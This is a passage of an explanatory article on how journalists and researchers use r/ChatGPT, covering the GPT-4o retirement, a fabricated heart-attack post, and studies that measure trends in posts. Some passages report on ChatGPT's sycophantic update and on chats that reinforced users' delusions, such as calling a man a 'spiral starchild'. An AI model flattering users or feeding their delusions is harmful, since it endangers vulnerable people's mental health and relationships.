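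OpenAI gave users more control over ChatGPT's tone but still did not let them turn off the safety routing. On 12 November it introduced an updated set of styles with GPT-5.1, including "Friendly" and "Candid", and on 19 December it added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", who needed time to move work such as creative ideation elsewhere and preferred its conversational style. It said this feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The new settings match what users had asked for, although a company retiring a popular product has an obvious reason to say that feedback shaped its successors.

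OpenAI also reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. Most people used ChatGPT for free and could not select the model, so the percentage understates demand among those who could.

GPT-4o's remaining users protested again. During a live podcast with Altman, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman didn't address the retirement directly, but said people's relationships with chatbots were now something "we got to worry about more". Some users tried to build substitutes through the API. This time OpenAI kept to its retirement date. In August it had given no warning and misjudged what users wanted. By February it had a newer model with adjustable warmth, six months of usage figures,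 and growing concern about emotional dependence on GPT-4o.

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before GPT-4o's retirement, but OpenAI gave users only fifteen days. In May 2026, it gave o3 users 90 days' notice of that model's retirement in August. The longer period fits the lesson OpenAI said it had learned from GPT-4o, though the company did not link the two.

### Staff on r/ChatGPT in 2026

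There is little sign that OpenAI's executives returned to r/ChatGPT in 2026 after appearing there in October 2024 and August 2025. As of April 2026, a list of AMAs on OpenAI's developer forum had no entries for that year. But the list also omits the AMAs of August and November 2025, and staff could have answered individual posts without attracting coverage.

OpenAI is not known to have held an AMA on r/ChatGPT for either GPT-6 release. It announced GPT-6 Astra in early September and gave it first to a limited set of organisations, while paying ChatGPT users were to get it in the "coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, the co-founder who had answered questions on r/MachineLearning in 2016, presented the model at a briefing for reporters. A version of GPT-6 for ordinary chats followed on 7 October.

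OpenAI reversed another probably unpopular decision that autumn. On 29 September it emailed some Pro 200 subscribers about a cut to their usage limits for ChatGPT's work and coding tools, and a month later it cancelled the cut. Its release notes gave no reason. Subscribers may well have complained, but OpenAI could also have had more computing power to offer, since it doubled the allowance on two other Pro plans the day it cancelled the cut.

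## What journalists and researchers took from the forum

Reporters have used r/ChatGPT for tips, for quotations that convey how users feel, and for news when OpenAI's executives answer questions there. Researchers study thousands of its posts at once and have to work out whom those posts represent, which is often harder than the reporter's usual task of checking whether a single post is true.

### From a thread to a company statement

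On Sunday 15 September 2024, the user SentuBill posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT seemed to have started a conversation by asking, "How was your first week at high school?" SentuBill asked whether it had messaged first, and it replied that it had. Lifehacker's *Was ChatGPT Really Starting Conversations With Users?* traced the screenshot to r/ChatGPT, and ITC.ua reported that it quickly drew nearly 7,000 likes. Other users described similar messages, including one that followed up on somebody's health symptoms.

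In *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024), Laptop Mag first guessed that OpenAI was running an A/B test of a new feature. The magazine asked OpenAI and added the company's reply to the article on 17 September. OpenAI said the cause was a bug, which it had fixed. When a user's message failed to send and appeared blank, the model responded anyway, either generically or with a detail from ChatGPT's memory of the user.

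SentuBill had shared a link to the conversation's log, which some publications wrongly said confirmed the exchange. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Says It’s Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users* that the developer Benjamin de Kraker showed anyone could produce a very similar log by instructing ChatGPT in advance to open with a question, then deleting their own first message. OpenAI's statement made the screenshot much easier to believe because it confirmed that the fault existed, but the company did not vouch for SentuBill's conversation in particular.

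The reporters' questions led OpenAI to explain the bug publicly within two days. It is unclear whether the thread also prompted the repair, since OpenAI did not say how it had learned of the bug.

Other outlets published without an answer from OpenAI. MSPoweruser's *Forget ghosted Tinder matches. ChatGPT can text you first now* presented the bug as a new ability. *ChatGPT conversation allegedly started without user's input* (2024) was more careful, calling the story a claim and noting that Laptop Mag was still waiting to hear from OpenAI.

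In spring 2025, users in a forum thread titled "ChatGPT induced psychosis" described partners and relatives who had come to believe that the chatbot was divine or had given them a cosmic mission, according to DailyAI's *ChatGPT Is Making People Think They’re Gods and Their Families Are Terrified* (2025). The thread seems to have been the starting point for Miles Klee's reporting in Rolling Stone. He interviewed people who had watched this happen, including a 41-year-old woman whose marriage had ended. Her husband had cried as he read her the messages in which ChatGPT called him a "spiral starchild".

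Klee also consulted outside experts, including Nate Sharadin of the Center for AI Safety, who thought that people with existing tendencies towards delusion now had a constant conversational partner to share their delusions with. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* noted that OpenAI did not respond to Rolling Stone's questions. The thread's title had popularised "psychosis", a diagnosis that the posters were in no position to make. In a later KQED interview, *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, Klee said a psychiatrist had told him that "delusions" was more accurate.

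Klee's interviews established that real people were behind accounts of this kind, but not how often it happened or whether ChatGPT had caused the delusions or only encouraged them. OpenAI could look for the cause of the September bug in its own systems and explain it in a few sentences, but no similar check could determine what had happened in someone's marriage.

### Quotations and executives' answers

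To convey users' anger at losing GPT-4o in August 2025, Platformer quoted the post about anxiety and depression that had 10,000 upvotes. The post accused OpenAI of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". The upvotes showed that it resonated with other readers, so it could illustrate their anger even if nobody verified the writer's account of depression. Platformer also cited stronger evidence, including Altman's admission that people were unusually attached to particular models.

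Quotations are riskier when more of the argument depends on them. On 3 November 2026, TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* discussed a plan to give ChatGPT and Codex a single shared usage allowance. The headline doesn't identify who said the quoted words or on which site. The article is an opinion piece, and its writer only suspected that "plenty of paying customers" would be unhappy. OpenAI had said that most subscribers should not have to wait more often than before for their limits to reset. It was still preparing the change, so the person quoted could dread the new limits but could not have experienced them yet.

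An AMA needs less checking because reporters know who is speaking. The main danger is careless copying, as when NDTV attributed a user's words to Kevin Weil after the October 2024 session.

### A false post reported as fact

In late 2024 a user called sinebiryan wrote on r/ChatGPT that the chatbot had saved their life. They were working at 2 a.m. when their chest felt tight, and out of curiosity they typed their symptoms into ChatGPT, which told them to seek medical help at once. Doctors found the early stages of a heart attack and said that another hour's delay could have changed the outcome.

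The user sinebiryan had made up the post by asking ChatGPT to write that kind of story for Reddit, and posted the proof in a separate thread. The story spread quickly, and several outlets retold it as true. Landes, in *ChatGPT Saves Reddit User from Heart Attack, Highlighting AI’s Healthcare Potential*, said it showed that AI could be "a crucial first line of defense" in emergencies. Bored Panda's *Person Vents About Their Symptoms To ChatGPT On A Whim* illustrated it with stock photographs. BGR's *The Fake Story Of How ChatGPT Saved Someone's Life* has a correction at the top and the original, credulous article underneath.

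A reporter could have asked sinebiryan for a hospital record, or at least for the chatbot conversation. The hoax came to light only because sinebiryan confessed. The story was also easy to believe, since any sensible chatbot would give that advice to someone with those symptoms.

Two months later, another Reddit user credited ChatGPT with recognising rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle tissue, after a workout. NDTV reported this as an anonymous user's claim, while Madwantsi (2025), in *The life-saving potential of AI*, wrote that ChatGPT had saved the user's life. The story may well be true, but the earlier hoax was a good reason to present it as a claim, as NDTV did.

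Reporters did better with a hoax elsewhere on Reddit in January 2026. A supposed whistleblower accused an unnamed food delivery company of exploiting its drivers, in a post that got 86,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The upvotes showed only that people found the accusation plausible. Some news outlets lent it credibility. Several journalists then examined further evidence from the poster and showed that AI had generated it, as Jones (2026) reported in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*.

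### Who posts, and about what

One invented post matters much less to researchers who count many thousands of posts. Dai and colleagues collected posts from the forum's first three years, up to the end of November 2025. They left out deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments, which left 137,154 posts by 89,346 users. Most users posted once, and only 32 posted more than 50 times. On a typical day, about half of the posts came from people posting for the first time.

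A small group of regulars therefore does not produce most of what appears on r/ChatGPT. Organised protests can rely more on repeat posters. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts with the #Keep4o hashtag on X over nine days in August 2025 and found that they came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four posts each. One-time posters are limited as evidence, though, because something unusual has probably just happened to them and they rarely come back to say how it turned out.

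To find out what people were writing about, Dai and colleagues turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to find 128 recurring patterns in those numbers, with no more than four used to describe any one post. A language model gave each pattern a plain name, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". The researchers discarded 42 patterns that were too vague, too rare or outside their interest, and had the language model label every post for the other 86.

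Posts about therapy rose from 0.7% of all posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The two groups were mostly different people, since only 364 posts carried both labels. Writers in the therapy group used words like "trauma" and "anxiety", while those in the attachment group wrote about ChatGPT's "personality" and called it a "friend".

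Both trends turned upwards around May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues modelled each trend as a line that could bend only at one of twelve major releases, and the releases on either side of GPT-4o came in January and late July. The bend was therefore nearer to May than to either of those dates, but not necessarily in the week of the release. The researchers do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the change. OpenAI had also begun giving ChatGPT a memory of past conversations that April.

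The share of posts on a topic can also fall while use of ChatGPT for that topic grows. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6%, and posts about education from 5.1% to 1.2%, while ChatGPT's total use was growing fast. Dai and colleagues suggest that these uses had become routine and no longer seemed worth posting about, or that people had moved to more specialised subreddits. The rise in posts about therapy could therefore reflect more people using ChatGPT that way, more willingness to talk about it, or both.

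### An alert in October 2024

Dai and colleagues also asked how early somebody watching the forum could have noticed the change. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, works like a series of bets that a topic is growing. It starts with a stake of 1, and each day multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(x − 1.05m)

where x is the topic's average strength in that day's posts, m is its average before the test began, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the program sets from the results of earlier days. If the topic has not grown by more than 5%, the bets do not pay on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. The program therefore raises an alert when it passes 10. To watch several topics without more false alarms, it demands a larger win from each: 30 for three topics, 640 for 64.

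A test on the old posts showed that the program would have raised an alert about emotional reliance on ChatGPT on 20 October 2024 if it had monitored only that topic, and on 29 October if it had monitored three topics.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI discusses emotional reliance in its GPT-4o system card |
| 25 October 2024 | The Washington Post publishes an article on AI therapy |
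| 29 October 2024 | Therapy alert, with three topics watched |
| 16–17 December 2024 | Therapy alert, with all 64 topics watched |
| March 2025 | OpenAI publishes a four-week trial on users' emotional responses |
| 4–11 April 2025 | Alert about spirituality and metaphysics, with three topics watched |
| Late April 2025 | OpenAI releases and withdraws the sycophantic update |
| May 2025 | Rolling Stone reports on AI-fuelled delusions |

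The paper's abstract overstates the lead when it puts the October alert months before any public acknowledgement by OpenAI, as the paper's appendix makes clear. GPT-4o's system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's risks and the tests it ran, had a section of about 300 words on emotional reliance. According to Laptop Mag, the card reported that some testers had spoken of "shared bonds" with the model, and it called for further study. But OpenAI was describing a possible risk that it had seen in testing, while the forum's posts could have shown that the behaviour was spreading among the public.

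Newspapers were also writing about chatbot therapy by then, mostly through personal stories. The alert would have added a measurement of growth, but only if someone had already chosen therapy as one of the three topics to watch. The researchers chose it knowing how things had turned out. The mid-December date is more persuasive because a program that monitors everything does not require anyone to pick the right topic in advance. A person would still have had to decide that this alert mattered more than others.

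The posts behind the October alert would not have read like warnings either. A fifth of the posts about therapy were personal stories of how ChatGPT had helped, against 1.8% of posts overall. The program would not have flagged spirituality and metaphysics, the topic closest to Rolling Stone's story, until April 2025, about a month before the article. By then OpenAI had received warnings of its own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March Altman and other leaders received an influx of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman said in August 2025 that the company had been tracking such use for about a year, which would mean it started before the October alert.

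### Is it a complaint board?

For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits about AI and had a language model judge whether posts about a single company's AI were positive, neutral or negative. The share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the neutral share fell from roughly 45% to 33%. These findings offer some support for the view that r/ChatGPT is a complaint board, where people would be angry whatever OpenAI did.

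But negative posts about Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025, while positive ones rose from about 20% to 35%. If Reddit simply rewarded complaining, posts about both companies should have become more negative over time. The biggest improvement came with Claude 4 in 2025, when Anthropic also made its coding tool Claude Code widely available. By contrast, negative posts rose 10.3 percentage points in the weeks after GPT-5's release. Sentiment seems to depend a good deal on what the companies do, although Claude's users on Reddit may also include more programmers than ChatGPT's.

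These percentages cover more than r/ChatGPT. The forum and r/OpenAI together supplied 68% of the posts, but the figures for OpenAI also include what people wrote about it in rivals' subreddits. Rahimzadeh and colleagues analysed only text, so they missed the memes and screenshots that are popular on r/ChatGPT. Their language model also labelled somewhat too many posts as negative. In a check against 150 posts that people had labelled, it identified 40 of the 42 negative ones but wrongly marked about 11 others as negative. That could inflate the measured negativity, though it would not easily explain a rise for one company and a fall for another.

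Posts on r/ChatGPT suggest that users developed more settled ideas about what the product should do. Among posts asking for help, Dai and colleagues found that the share asking how to use ChatGPT or seeking guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025. The share saying that it did not work as expected rose from 17% to 32%.

The label "complaint board" fits a large part of what users posted in the week after GPT-5's release, when the forum was angriest, but most posts were about something else. Users wrote 4,898 posts that week, roughly five times the usual rate. Of these, 1,332 (27.2%) expressed anger at the new version, objected to losing GPT-4o, or reported missing conversations. Another 582 compared prices or plans, and some of those were surely complaints too.

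### From posts to people

At least 406 of those 1,332 complaints, or 30.5%, involved therapy, companionship or another emotional tie to the model, compared with 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. The gap supports Dai and colleagues' objection to judging impact by frequency alone. Someone who thought of GPT-4o as a friend may not accept a replacement, even if a programmer can usually get the work done with another model.

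The 30.5% is a share of complaints and OpenAI's 1.9% is a share of messages, so comparing them doesn't show that emotional use is sixteen times as common as OpenAI reported. Neither figure is a share of users. OpenAI had also just removed the model that emotionally attached users preferred, which gave them a particular reason to complain that week and presumably raised their share of the complaints.

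The number of posts about a problem depends on how many people have it and how likely each of them is to post, and a reader can't separate the two from the posts alone. Suppose each of the 406 emotional complaints came from a different person. If one in 1,000 affected users posted, there were 406,000 such users, or about 0.06% of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. If one in 100,000 posted, there were 40.6 million, or nearly 6%.

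Upvotes don't show how widely ChatGPT's users share a view. The 10,000 votes for the "bait-and-switch" post equal one for every 70,000 weekly users. Nearly all the others never saw the post, so their not voting doesn't mean they disagreed. Some people who voted for it may have liked the writing without missing GPT-4o. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, whiter and better educated than the general population, so even a vote by everyone on the forum would not represent ChatGPT's users, and collecting more posts from it would not correct that. Some posts also consist largely of long, poetic passages written by AI. In April 2025, when posts of this type were most common, they made up 6.8% of the total.

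A single genuine case can still reveal that a problem exists. The forum is good at producing a first case because it reaches millions of people who use ChatGPT in ways OpenAI did not plan for. The evidence is stronger when strangers independently report the same odd detail, as they did when ChatGPT seemed to send messages unprompted. Reporters can then contact the posters, and OpenAI can search its own records. To learn how common the problem is, someone has to count how many users or conversations are affected in a random sample. Outsiders keep returning to Reddit because, unlike OpenAI, they mostly cannot draw such a sample.
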